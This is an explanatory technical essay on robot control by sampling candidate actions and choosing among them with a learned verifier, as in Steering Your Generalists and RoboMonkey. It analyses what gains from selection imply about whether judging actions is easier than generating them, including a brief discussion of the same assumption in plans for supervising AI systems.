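# Choosing among sampled robot actions with a learned verifier, and whether the gains show that judging actions is easier than generating them

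## How robot actions are sampled, scored and chosen

Some robot systems choose each movement by sampling several possible movements from a trained model, scoring them with another trained model and carrying out the one with the highest score. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on six real-world tasks, including one in which a robot arm was given the instruction "put pepper in pot". The pepper is plastic, slippery and unevenly curved, and it falls if the arm grasps it slightly off the right point. At each step, the first model takes a camera image and the instruction and generates perhaps ten slightly different gripper movements. The second model scores each movement separately, using the same image and instruction. The arm makes the highest-scoring movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the pepper is in the pot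 or time runs out. The arm succeeded in 35% of trials with the scoring model and in 15% without it.

One explanation for such gains is that judging an action is easier than producing one. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, and states that "verifying proposals is often easier than generating a solution to a task". Whether robot experiments support that claim depends on what the scoring model does and what "easier" means.

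### The loop and its terms

A *policy*, or *generator*, is a model that produces an action from what the robot sees and usually an instruction. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which start from a model that already links images with text and then learn mostly from recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open-source example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations. In Kwok and colleagues' work, an action is seven numbers, with three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. Other policies produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before it looks again.

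A *candidate* is one action or chunk that the policy samples at a decision, before the robot acts. Candidates differ only if the policy's output is partly random. Nakamoto and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, because a policy that always returns the same action leaves nothing to choose from.

A *verifier* is a learned model that scores a candidate action before the robot executes it. One common type is the *value function*, which estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given state. Q(s, a) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where s is the state, a is the action, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

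*Best-of-N selection* samples N candidates, scores them and executes the one with the highest score. The policy stays fixed, and the verifier needs no access to its internals. Nakamoto and colleagues also describe a softer rule, which draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). A small β makes this rule nearly identical to best-of-N selection, while a large β makes it closer to a uniform random draw from the policy's samples. Both rules slow the robot down, because it has to sample and score the candidates before it acts. Kwok and colleagues' system takes about 650 milliseconds to do this for 16 candidates, which allows roughly one and a half decisions per second.

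*Uniform selection* picks one of the N candidates at random and is the baseline for any verifier. An *oracle selector* knows the true answer or outcome for every candidate, so its success rate is the upper bound for that set. *Headroom* is the difference in success between oracle and uniform selection on the same candidates, and the *recovered share* is the fraction of that difference that a real selector obtains. A *mixed state* is a decision at which some candidates lead to success and others to failure. A verifier can help only in mixed states, because if all ten grasps would drop the pepper, or all ten would hold it, choosing among them doesn't affect success.

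Trying every candidate action on a robot is laborious, so some researchers instead use recorded demonstrations to measure *action error*, the normalised distance between a candidate and the action the human demonstrator took in the same state.

### Where the method came from

Robot researchers were choosing among sampled actions with a learned score well before VLAs existed. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed gripper motion, the probability that the motion would end in a successful grasp. A small search over motions worked better than sampling at random and taking the motion with the highest probability. The system sampled 64 motions, fitted a bell curve to the best 6, sampled 64 more from that curve, and went through three such rounds before it moved.

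*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) kept the search, using two rounds, but replaced the grasp predictor with a value function. This let the robots choose actions whose benefit comes later, such as pushing an object clear of its neighbours before grasping it. After training on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts, the robots picked up unseen objects 96% of the time. The system had no separate policy network. It sampled candidate actions from a bell curve, so all of its learned skill was in the value function that scored them.

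*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) pairs a skilled generator with a separate judge, as current systems do. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step, and it learns only to imitate the actions in a fixed dataset. The judge is a value function trained separately on the same dataset, and the two are combined only when the system acts. In theory, the system should draw candidates at random with weights computed from the value function, but taking the candidate with the highest value tended to work better in practice.

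Candidates are taken from an imitator because a value function can badly overrate actions unlike any in its training data, and an imitator rarely proposes such actions. Sampling from the imitator therefore already does some of the judging by filtering the actions, and a verifier that works well on these candidates may fail on arbitrary ones.

The term "verifier" and much of the argument that judging is easier than generating come from language-model research. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a language model write 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem, ranked them with a trained verifier and returned the top one. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times bigger. They attribute the gain partly to "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". *V-STaR* (2024) calls this procedure best-of-k.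 Nakamoto and colleagues cite both this work and IDQL as precedents, but point out that a maths solution is judged once, while a robot makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the next camera image.

### What a verifier learns from

Demonstrations are the easiest training signal to obtain because the recordings already exist. Kwok and colleagues train their verifier to prefer whichever of two candidate actions is closer to the demonstrator's, which requires no hand labeling. But this treats an equally good grasp as worse if it differs from the demonstrator's.

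A verifier can also learn from rewards. Demonstration datasets usually don't include them, so Nakamoto and colleagues add them by labelling the last three steps of every recorded episode as completing the task and all earlier steps as not completing it. A value function trained on these labels estimates how directly an action leads towards completion. But this scheme treats every recorded episode as a success. Kalashnikov and colleagues used the actual outcome of each attempt, giving a reward of 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end and 0 otherwise.

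A verifier can also learn directly from labelled successes and failures, ideally those of the policy whose candidates it will later score. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions from their generator for each of 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A computer can produce all 750,000 labels by comparing two numbers for each solution. Levine and colleagues collected a similar number of grasp attempts, over 800,000, but this took two months with between 6 and 14 robots running at a time. Each attempt yielded one training example for every image taken along the way, pairing the image with the remaining path to the final grasp position and the result of the grasp.

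Verifiers are attractive for maths partly because labels take almost no effort to produce once someone has written down the correct answer. A robot has to move to produce a label, and this difference matters for any comparison between the two fields.

### Judging before and after execution

In best-of-N selection, the robot must choose an action before it moves, so the verifier always has to predict an outcome, such as whether a grasp will hold. This differs from checking something that has already happened, such as whether the pepper is in the pot, which can be done from a photograph.

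Kalashnikov and colleagues judged a robot's actions both before and after it took them. To find out whether an attempt had succeeded, the robot dropped whatever it was holding, and a program compared camera images to see whether an object had appeared. To predict whether a movement would lead to success, they needed a network with 1.2 million parameters, trained on the 580,000 attempts for up to 15 million steps. The comparison is not quite fair, because that network also served as a policy, but it gives a sense of how much harder it is to predict success than to detect it.

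Predicting the outcome of an action is hard partly because the image does not show how slippery the pepper is or how firmly the gripper will close. The outcome also depends on everything the robot does afterwards. Even after a good grasp, the robot fails if the policy opens the gripper too early, which was one of the faults that Nakamoto and colleagues observed in Octo, the policy they set out to improve. A value function therefore always scores an action together with an assumed way of continuing. Depending on the training method, that may be the behaviour in the recorded data or the best behaviour that the data support. Neither is the behaviour of the policy that will control the robot, so a score that is accurate for the assumed continuation can still be wrong for what the robot actually does next.

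Some systems make the prediction explicit. A *world action model* generates an action chunk together with a visual prediction of its result, and a verifier can then score the predicted image. The verifier judges the result as if the action had already happened, but the difficulty now lies in predicting the image, which may be wrong.

### Four meanings of "easier"

The *generator-verifier gap* is the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing it. Researchers use the phrase for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

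Complexity theory compares the computation needed to check an answer with the computation needed to find it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many trials but checking a filled grid is trivial. A more formal example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. A computer can quickly check a proposed route by confirming that each link exists and that no point is missing or repeated. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a route, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proposed route serves as a certificate because the route and the network contain everything needed to check it.

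A robot action is not a certificate in this sense, because seven numbers and a camera image are not enough to establish whether a grasp will hold. The verifier has to predict the outcome, whereas a Sudoku checker only has to inspect the completed grid. The comparison also fits generation poorly. Sudoku is hard to solve because there are so many combinations to search, but Kalashnikov and colleagues searched the space of gripper commands with 128 samples per decision. A robot with a perfect judge of single actions would need little else to generate good ones. Long action chunks are harder to search, since ten seven-number commands already contain seventy numbers. For single actions, complexity theory provides an analogy for the claim that judging is easier than generating, but little support for it.

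"Easier" can also mean easier to learn, from less data or with a smaller model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) discusses this sense for language models, treating policies as generators and reward models (models that score outputs) as verifiers. It argues that if the rule for telling good outputs from bad is simpler than the rule for producing good ones, it should take fewer examples to learn. It also notes that large neural networks can learn simple rules without needing more examples than smaller networks do. The argument therefore depends on how simple the rule is, and a small parameter count is at best an indirect sign of that.

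Cobbe and colleagues offer some evidence for this claim in maths. Their verifiers improved faster with added data than a generator trained in the ordinary way, and a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator. With little training data, however, the verifiers brought no benefit. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that the small verifiers may rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" that happen to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such heuristics would still be useful, but relying on them falls short of understanding the solutions.

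A model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models whose output probabilities also served as scores learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles accurately but still could not produce them. However, a proposed Hamiltonian cycle can be checked directly against the graph.

A narrower claim is that a single model may rank its own outputs better than it samples them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines this gap for any pair of generator and verifier, and gives special attention to the case where both are the same model. If reweighting the outputs by the model's own scores raises their average quality, the model has information that its sampling doesn't use, and further training might make use of it. For a robot, the equivalent would be a VLA that scores its own candidate actions. A separately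 trained verifier can't test this claim, since it may have learned from data that the policy never had.

The weakest claim is that one particular verifier beats random choice on one particular policy's candidates. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses such a definition, under which a positive gap exists whenever the selected answer is right more often than a single sampled answer. The paper finds such gaps with majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote almost every time, and accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100%. This is a large gap under the definition, even though majority voting doesn't examine any of the solutions.

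A robot's sampled actions can cluster around a good one, for instance when most of them point towards the correct grasp and a few stray. A selector that favoured the middle of the cluster would then beat random choice even if it couldn't tell a good grasp from a bad one. So when success rises from 15% to 35% with a verifier, the result shows that selection helped with that policy on that task. It takes further evidence to show that the verifier judges actions well, and still more to show that judging actions is easier to learn than generating them.

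### The same assumption in AI supervision

Whether judging is easier than generating also matters outside robotics, because some plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that it is. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out this assumption in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". He planned for AI systems to produce most of the research on making AI safe, while people evaluate it with AI assistance. If evaluation is easier, people can supervise work that they could not have done themselves. In support, he cites the widespread belief among computer scientists that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, as well as everyday cases such as consumer products and peer review. He also lists exceptions. For example, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

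Critics object that the argument from complexity theory is close to circular, because it draws on problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Defenders reply that a person who delegates work can send back whatever is too hard to check and ask for something easier to check. This reply is more convincing for research papers and computer code than for best-of-N selection on a robot, where the verifier must choose one of the N candidates within a fraction of a second, however unclear they all are.

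Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation still is than generation without feedback from the real world. His example is code that a reviewer must approve without running it, because running it might be dangerous. A robot's verifier must likewise score every action before the robot executes it. But grasping a plastic pepper is harmless, so researchers can execute the action afterwards and check whether the score was right.

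## What an improvement from selection does and does not imply

After a verifier has scored the candidate actions, researchers can execute them to measure how much choosing well could improve the success rate. They restore the same state before executing each candidate and let the robot continue in the same way afterwards. The outcomes give the success rates of uniform selection (U), the oracle selector (O) and the verifier (S) on the same candidates. The headroom is O − U, and the share of it that the verifier recovers is (S − U)/(O − U).

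### Which states contribute headroom

If a fraction q of the candidates in a state lead to success, uniform selection succeeds there with probability q. The oracle succeeds whenever at least one candidate does. A mixed state therefore contributes 1 − q to the headroom, and any other state contributes nothing. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, write this for n states as

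headroom = (1/n) × the sum of (1 − q) over the mixed states,

and measured about 10 percentage points of headroom for one policy in simulated household tasks.

A policy's average success rate doesn't determine how much selection could improve it. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time. If each candidate has a 50% chance of success in every state, an oracle choosing between two candidates succeeds 75% of the time. If instead every candidate fails in half the states and succeeds in the other half, the oracle stays at 50% however many candidates it gets. The same effect occurs in language models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about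 a third of the problems.

The recovered share is undefined when O equals U, and negative when a verifier does worse than random choice. When few states are mixed, a handful of lucky or unlucky choices can change it a lot.

### Gains from a poor judge, and none from a perfect one

Suppose a policy picks a good action 60% of the time and the robot samples two candidates. Both are good with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both are bad with probability 0.16, and one of each with probability 0.48. If the judge picks the good action in 60% of these mixed pairs, success rises to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648, a gain of 4.8 points, even though the judge errs in 40% of the cases where its choice matters. In general, the gain is 2p(1 − p)(a − ½), where p is the policy's success rate and a is the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs. This is positive for any judge better than a coin toss, so a gain doesn't show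 that judging is easy.

A lack of improvement doesn't show that judging is hard either. If both candidates would fail, even a perfect judge can't choose a successful one. The table compares the poor judge with two perfect ones, each choosing between two candidates from a policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

| Candidates | Judge | U | O | S | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds with probability 60% in every state | Right on 60% of mixed pairs | 60% | 84% | 64.8% | 20% |
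| All succeed in 60% of states and all fail in the rest | Perfect | 60% | 60% | 60% | Undefined |
| All succeed in 55% of states, all fail in 35%, and each has an even chance in the other 10% | Perfect | 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

In the last row, a perfect judge gains 2.5 points, about half as much as the poor judge in the first row. Ranking two judges by their gains can therefore give the wrong order if they were tested with different policies or tasks.

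The policy's 60% may represent far more skill than the judge's 60%, because a coin toss would get half of the mixed pairs right, whereas a random gripper movement would almost never pick up a pepper. The matching percentages therefore don't show that the two tasks are equally hard.

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap as the improvement from reweighting outputs by their scores, so under this definition a gain from selection is the gap itself rather than evidence for it. The gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with true quality among the outputs for each prompt. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect result. For the first row of the table, this would be 4.8/40, or 12%, compared with a recovered share of 20%. The relative gap falls when the generator produces no good outputs, even if no verifier could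 have chosen better.

### Noisy scores and many candidates

Robots often choose among more than two candidates, whose outcomes differ by degrees. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true values in a state, and r the correlation between score and true value. If scores and values follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate whose score lies z standard deviations above average has a true value that is rσz above average, in expectation. The highest of N scores lies m(N) standard deviations above average, so

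expected gain = r × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

A judge with r = 0.3 puts only about 60% of pairs in the right order, like the poor judge in the first example. It gains 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53σ when choosing among 16 candidates. A perfect judge choosing between two candidates gains 0.56σ, only slightly more. Sampling more candidates can make up for poor judgement, though with diminishing returns. Going from 4 candidates to 100 requires 25 times as much sampling but multiplies the gain by only about 2.4.

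Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge would gain σ × m(N), so the share of that gain the learned judge recovers is r. This share doesn't change with the number of candidates or how much they differ, so it measures the judge better than the gain does.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution and that r and σ describe candidates within a single state. A score that rises as the gripper nears the pot may correlate well with success over a whole recording but still be of little use for choosing among ten similar grasps. Iyengar measured a mild version of this problem in software repair. A correct attempt outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks, but only 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same task, because scores were generally higher on easier tasks.

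Normality is the least safe assumption, because success is all or nothing and the correlation may not hold for extreme scores. Iyengar derives an exact formula for all-or-nothing outcomes that does not assume normality. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, Y the score of a correct candidate, and H(Y) the probability that another candidate scores lower. Best-of-N selection then picks a correct candidate with probability Np times the average of H(Y)^(N−1). For N = 2 this reduces to the calculation with mixed pairs. As N grows, the success rate approaches the fraction of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. If a flaw in the verifier gives some bad actions top scores, adding candidates can therefore lower the robot's success rate, even though the scores are informative on average.

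If a judge only accepts or rejects actions, sampling more candidates can raise success only up to a fixed limit. Suppose 60% of the policy's candidates are good, the judge accepts 60% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, and the robot executes a random accepted candidate. Good actions then make up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of those accepted, so success can't exceed that rate however many candidates the robot samples.

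### Choosing by the policy's own value function

The standard policy improvement argument shows that selection can't lower the expected return if candidates are ranked by their exact values. Let Q(s, a) be the exact expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and the fixed policy controls it from then on. The policy's expected return in s is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions it samples. The highest of N values is never below their average, so taking the best candidate once and then returning to the policy can't lower the expected return. This holds in every state, so adding selection one decision at a time shows that selecting at every decision is also at least as good as following the policy.

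*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) proves a related result for a value function that assumes the robot will keep selecting the best of N samples, which matches how the robot will actually behave. With N = 1, this is the value function of the original policy. Increasing N never makes the policy worse, and as N grows, the policy approaches the best one that uses only actions the original policy can sample.

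Their proofs assume a finite table of states and actions and exact values. They also bound the loss from drawing a limited number of samples. Let Δ be the largest loss in any one state from choosing among N samples instead of among all the actions the policy could produce. The loss in long-run value is then at most γ/(1 − γ) times Δ, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99, so small losses at each decision can add up over a long task.

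A learned value function has no such guarantee. If each score can be wrong by up to ε, the verifier may choose a candidate whose true value is as much as 2ε below the best one's. When the candidates' true values differ by less than that, the choice may be no better than random, or worse. The policy improvement argument shows why accurate scores help, but not how hard they are to learn.

### A perfect judge of actions is already a generator

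Let Q* be the optimal value function, which gives the expected return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The action with the highest Q* is optimal by definition, so a program that searches all actions and executes the one with the highest Q* is an optimal policy, without any trained generator. The grasping system of Kalashnikov and colleagues worked roughly this way, using a learned approximation of Q* and a small search.

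*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows that the optimal action values, Q*, are easy to convert into the optimal policy when policies keep some randomness. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*), so taking the logarithm of the probabilities recovers the values, up to a constant in each state that doesn't affect the ranking of actions. The paper concludes that learning Q* is effectively learning the optimal policy. Going from a reward to a policy is harder because it requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

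The argument from language models that judging is easier than generating applies only partly to robots. A reward model scores a finished text, and a rule for judging finished results can be much simpler than a policy. But a robot's verifier has to approximate a value function, and a perfect verifier would be no simpler than a policy.

If the value function predicts the return from taking an action and then following the current policy, a full search gives one round of improvement rather than an optimal policy. The result is still a generator at least as good as the original.

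The equivalence applies only to a verifier that judges every possible action perfectly. A verifier that only has to rank a competent policy's candidates may have much less to learn.

### Where judging could still be easier

Judging and generating still differ in how long the search takes. Suppose one in a million random action chunks is good. At the speed of Kwok and colleagues' system, 16 candidates in 650 milliseconds, a robot with a perfect judge would need about 11 hours to check a million of them. With a policy that proposes a good chunk one time in ten, it would need to check only about ten on average. For long chunks, then, a perfect judge could generate actions by searching random candidates in principle, but it would be too slow in practice.

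*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) proves that judging can be far easier than generating for Ising models, which assign probabilities to arrangements of many interacting two-valued variables. Someone who has the model's parameters can easily compare the probabilities of two arrangements, but producing new samples can be computationally intractable, even with both the parameters and many training samples. The proof relies on cryptography, which is designed to make search hard. In contrast, nearby gripper movements often have similar outcomes, so a search can gradually find better ones.

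A judge could also be easier to learn if its rule is simpler, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues for language models. The paper shows that learning a reward model first gives the same policy as training the policy directly if policies and reward models can express equivalent functions and training finds the exact optimum. In its experiments on summarising text, however, learning a reward model first did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, although both methods used the same human preferences and the same starting model. The paper attributes this to the simpler rule for judging summaries.

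To test this, the experimenters changed the task in ways that should remove the advantage of judging. With two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, the benefit shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person. A judge needs the reference to compute this score, and anyone who has the reference can copy it. These results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task.

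Measuring robot actions by their distance from a demonstrator's action resembles the ROUGE-L case, because anyone who knows which movement the demonstrator would have made can make that movement. By this reasoning, a verifier that learns to prefer the closer of two candidates, as Kwok and colleagues' does, must learn a rule no simpler than the policy's, at least if it is to be accurate everywhere. It could still be useful if a rough idea of the right movement is enough to rank the candidates.

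A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a given model to check. *Mind the Gap* tested this by having language models score their own answers to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was correct on 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering them by its own scores added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version was correct on 2.1% and gained nothing, even though its 128 attempts per puzzle included two to three correct solutions on average that a reliable checker could have selected. On trivia questions, even the largest model gained less than one point. The paper attributes this to recall, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

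*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) shows that in control problems the value function can be more complex than the policy. It constructs decision problems in which a very shallow circuit can compute the best action, but computing that action's exact value is as hard as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit. In another family of problems, the rewards and the effects of actions are simple, but both the best action and its value are hard to compute. These are worst cases built for a proof, and a verifier only needs to rank actions correctly, not compute their exact values. Still, the first family disproves the general claim that value functions are simpler than policies.

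*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports that, in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, performance often depends less on learning the values than on how the method turns them into a policy and how well that policy performs in new states. In such cases, the value function contains information that isn't reflected in the policy, and selecting among sampled actions could make use of some of it. However, the resulting gains may reflect a weakness in how people train policies rather than show that judging actions is easier than generating them.

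### What changes when there are many decisions

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how the generator and the judge jointly limit selection. They compare best-of-N selection with a better policy that one would like to match. Coverage, C, measures how rarely the generator produces that policy's answers. If the better policy always gives one particular answer and the generator gives it with probability q, then C = 1/q. The judge's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the generator's own samples. For large enough N, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

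R × C/N + ε√N,

where R is the maximum reward. More candidates reduce C/N, which reflects the risk that no good answer is in the set. They also increase ε√N, which reflects the risk that an overrated answer wins.

No selection method can guarantee a shortfall from the better policy below ¼ε√C. For example, if the generator gives the right answer 5% of the time (C = 20) and the judge's error ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee coming within 0.11 of the better policy. A disappointing result may therefore be due as much to the generator's coverage as to the judge.

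This analysis covers a single prompt with independent samples. Over a series of choices, selection may take a robot to states that the original policy seldom reached. An error rate measured on the original policy's states is a poor guide to the accuracy of the verifier's scores there. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also assumes that the effect of each step is known and certain, since adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text. A robot's verifier has to learn how objects slip and fall as well as what counts as success. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat long sequences of decisions, but with exact values, whereas a robot with a learned verifier has to handle long sequences with inexact values.

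*Verify to Amplify* (2026) covers part of this combination for step-by-step reasoning in language models. In its setting, learned verifiers can make weak generators reliable, even though the generators may change what they propose in response to the verifier's earlier decisions. But these verifiers learn through interaction. Learning only from records of a perfect verifier can take many times more examples, and the gap grows with the complexity of the possible verifiers. If something similar holds for robots, recorded demonstrations alone would be an inefficient way to train a verifier.

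Long sequences also make a small improvement in judgement look large. Nakamoto and colleagues reported a rise in success from 15% to 35% for the plastic pepper. If the task required 20 independent decisions to go right, raising each decision's success rate from about 91% to 95% would produce that gain. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

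## Tests against a recorded expert action

The easiest way to test a selector is on a demonstration dataset, without a robot. Researchers sample candidate actions for states in the dataset and measure each candidate's error relative to the expert's recorded action. A computer can do this for thousands of candidates per state, but nobody executes them, so the test doesn't show whether they would succeed.

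Kwok and colleagues used this design to argue that robots benefit from sampling more actions. They drew 1,000 states from Bridge V2, a dataset of over 40,000 recordings of a WidowX robot arm in 24 environments, and generated 10,000 candidate actions for each state. They measured each candidate's error as the normalised root-mean-square difference between its seven numbers and the demonstrator's.

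The test compared three ways of generating candidates. Policy sampling draws every candidate from OpenVLA. Gaussian perturbation draws only four actions from OpenVLA, fits a bell curve to them and draws all the candidates from that curve. Random sampling ignores the image and the instruction and picks each of the seven numbers in an action uniformly at random.

An oracle selector then chose the candidate with the lowest error. With 10,000 candidates, OpenVLA's error fell by 59.3%. Policy sampling gave the lowest errors, and Gaussian perturbation came close with much less computation. The error e fell roughly as a power law in the number of candidates k,

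log e ≈ log a + b log k,

where a and b are fitted constants. Three other policies, CogACT, Octo and SpatialVLA, followed the same pattern.

When the oracle chose from more than 100 random actions, its choice was also closer to the demonstrator's action than OpenVLA's *greedy* action, the one a policy produces when it always takes the most probable value. Kwok and colleagues conclude that robot control should not be framed "purely as a generation problem", and that generating varied candidates and verifying them can improve it substantially.

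### The oracle already has the answer

Random actions contain no information about the scene, so the oracle must supply whatever makes the chosen action suitable. The oracle can rank the candidates because it has the demonstrator's action, which it could return instead with zero error.

An oracle that reported only the exact distance from each candidate to the demonstrator's action would normally reveal that action after eight candidates. Each squared distance gives an equation in the action's seven unknown numbers. Subtracting one of the eight equations from the other seven cancels the squared unknowns and leaves seven linear equations, which normally have exactly one solution. Satellite navigation finds a position from distances in a similar way.

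The result with random actions is evidence against the claim that judging actions is easier than generating them, at least when single actions must be judged accurately. An action is only seven numbers, so random sampling soon produces one near any given target, and the hard part is knowing which one it is. A learned verifier that chose among a few hundred random actions as well as the oracle does would imitate the demonstrators better than OpenVLA, so learning it can't be easier than learning a policy as accurate as OpenVLA.

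### A power law from geometry alone

A short calculation, which is not in the RoboMonkey paper, shows why the error would fall as a power law even if the candidates had nothing to do with robots. Let the demonstrator's action be a point in d dimensions, and scatter N candidates at random around it. For a small distance r, the chance that a given candidate lands within r of the target is about c × r^d, where c depends on how densely the sampler covers that region. The chance that all N candidates miss is then

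(1 − c r^d)^N ≈ exp(−N c r^d).

This drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as r passes (cN)^(−1/d), so the distance to the nearest candidate is typically proportional to N^(−1/d). On a log-log plot this is a straight line with slope −1/d, the same form as the fitted curve. For example, if N darts land at random on a board, the distance from the bullseye to the nearest dart follows the same law with d = 2.

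The law also explains why further gains take many more candidates. Ten times as many candidates bring the nearest one ten times closer on a line, but only about 1.5 times closer in six dimensions. Gaussian perturbation works in six dimensions because it varies the three shifts and three rotations but gives every candidate the same gripper setting. If the law held from the first candidate, going from 1 to 10,000 would reduce the error by 78%.

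The measured reduction of 59.3% is smaller than the law predicts, for several plausible reasons. The law describes large N and fits poorly when N is small. In states where the demonstrator's action lies at the edge of the policy's samples, c is tiny, so it takes more candidates to get one close to that action. If the gripper setting shared by all candidates is wrong, adding candidates can't correct it.

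Geometry may not explain the whole curve, but one would expect a power law even without any special property of VLAs. The useful information is in the height of the curves. Policy sampling gives lower errors than random sampling because OpenVLA places more of its candidates near the demonstrator's action. This difference reflects the generator's coverage and doesn't show whether a verifier could find the good candidates without knowing the demonstrator's action.

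### Training a verifier to estimate closeness

When a robot is working, there is no demonstrator's action to compare with, so the verifier has to estimate from the image and the instruction which candidate is closest to what a demonstrator would have done. To train such a verifier, Kwok and colleagues sample candidates from a policy at each recorded state, group similar candidates into clusters and keep one representative of each. They form every pair of representatives and label the one closer to the demonstrator's action as the winner. Ten representatives would give 45 pairs from a single state. The full training set has 20 million comparisons.

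The verifier learns to give the winner a higher score. Let G be the winner's score minus the loser's, and D the difference between their action errors. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(G − α(D − |G|)²),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With α = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which σ(G) is the probability that the winner beats the loser. The term with α is a margin that links the gap in scores to the gap in errors. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss for a single pair is lowest at G = D + 1/(2α), which is D + 5 for the value they chose, α = 0.1. Average errors in their tests are between 0.1 and 0.2, so the constant 5 outweighs D. The margin's main effect is probably to stop the scores from growing without limit.

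The margin helped only slightly. On 10,000 pairs of clearly different actions, the verifier reached 84% precision and 87% recall with α = 0.1, compared with 81% and 85% without the margin. A stronger margin, α = 1, did slightly worse than none. So even when two actions differ clearly, the verifier is wrong about one time in six, and candidates from a narrow bell curve are likely to be harder to tell apart.

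The verifier is LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. It has about 7 billion parameters, as many as OpenVLA, so the experiment is not evidence that a smaller model is enough for judging actions.

The 20 million comparisons also contain less new information than a reader might expect from their number, because each label is calculated from two sampled actions and one recorded action. The verifier can learn from the pairs what kinds of mistakes the policy makes, but all their information about good actions comes from the demonstrators.

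On the real robot, the system samples five actions from OpenVLA, fits a normal distribution to their shifts and rotations, and sets the gripper by majority vote among the five. It then draws 16 candidates from the distribution, scores them with the verifier and executes the highest-scoring one. All 16 share the same gripper setting, so the verifier never chooses between opening and closing the gripper. Voting can help without any judgement of the candidates, as it can in language models.

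### How much error the learned verifier removes

To test the verifier offline, Kwok and colleagues again sampled 64 actions from OpenVLA for each of 1,000 recorded states. The verifier's choices had 21% less error than greedy decoding. In the same test, V-GPS, the value function of Nakamoto and colleagues, reduced error by only 6% and did worse when choosing among more than 8 candidates.

If the oracle's power law held from 1 to 10,000 candidates, an oracle choosing among 64 would reduce the error by about a third, and the verifier would achieve roughly 60% of that reduction. The true share could be quite different, since the law may not hold for small numbers of candidates and the two experiments may not have used the same baseline.

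The test favours RoboMonkey's verifier over V-GPS because it measures what RoboMonkey's verifier was trained to predict. V-GPS learned from task completion, so it could prefer a good grasp that differs from the demonstrator's, and the test would count this as an error. The gap between 21% and 6% shows which verifier better predicts what the demonstrator did, but it is much weaker evidence of which one judges actions better.

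The states for this test also came from the same pool of recordings as the verifier's training pairs, so some of the 21% could reflect memorization of particular demonstrations.

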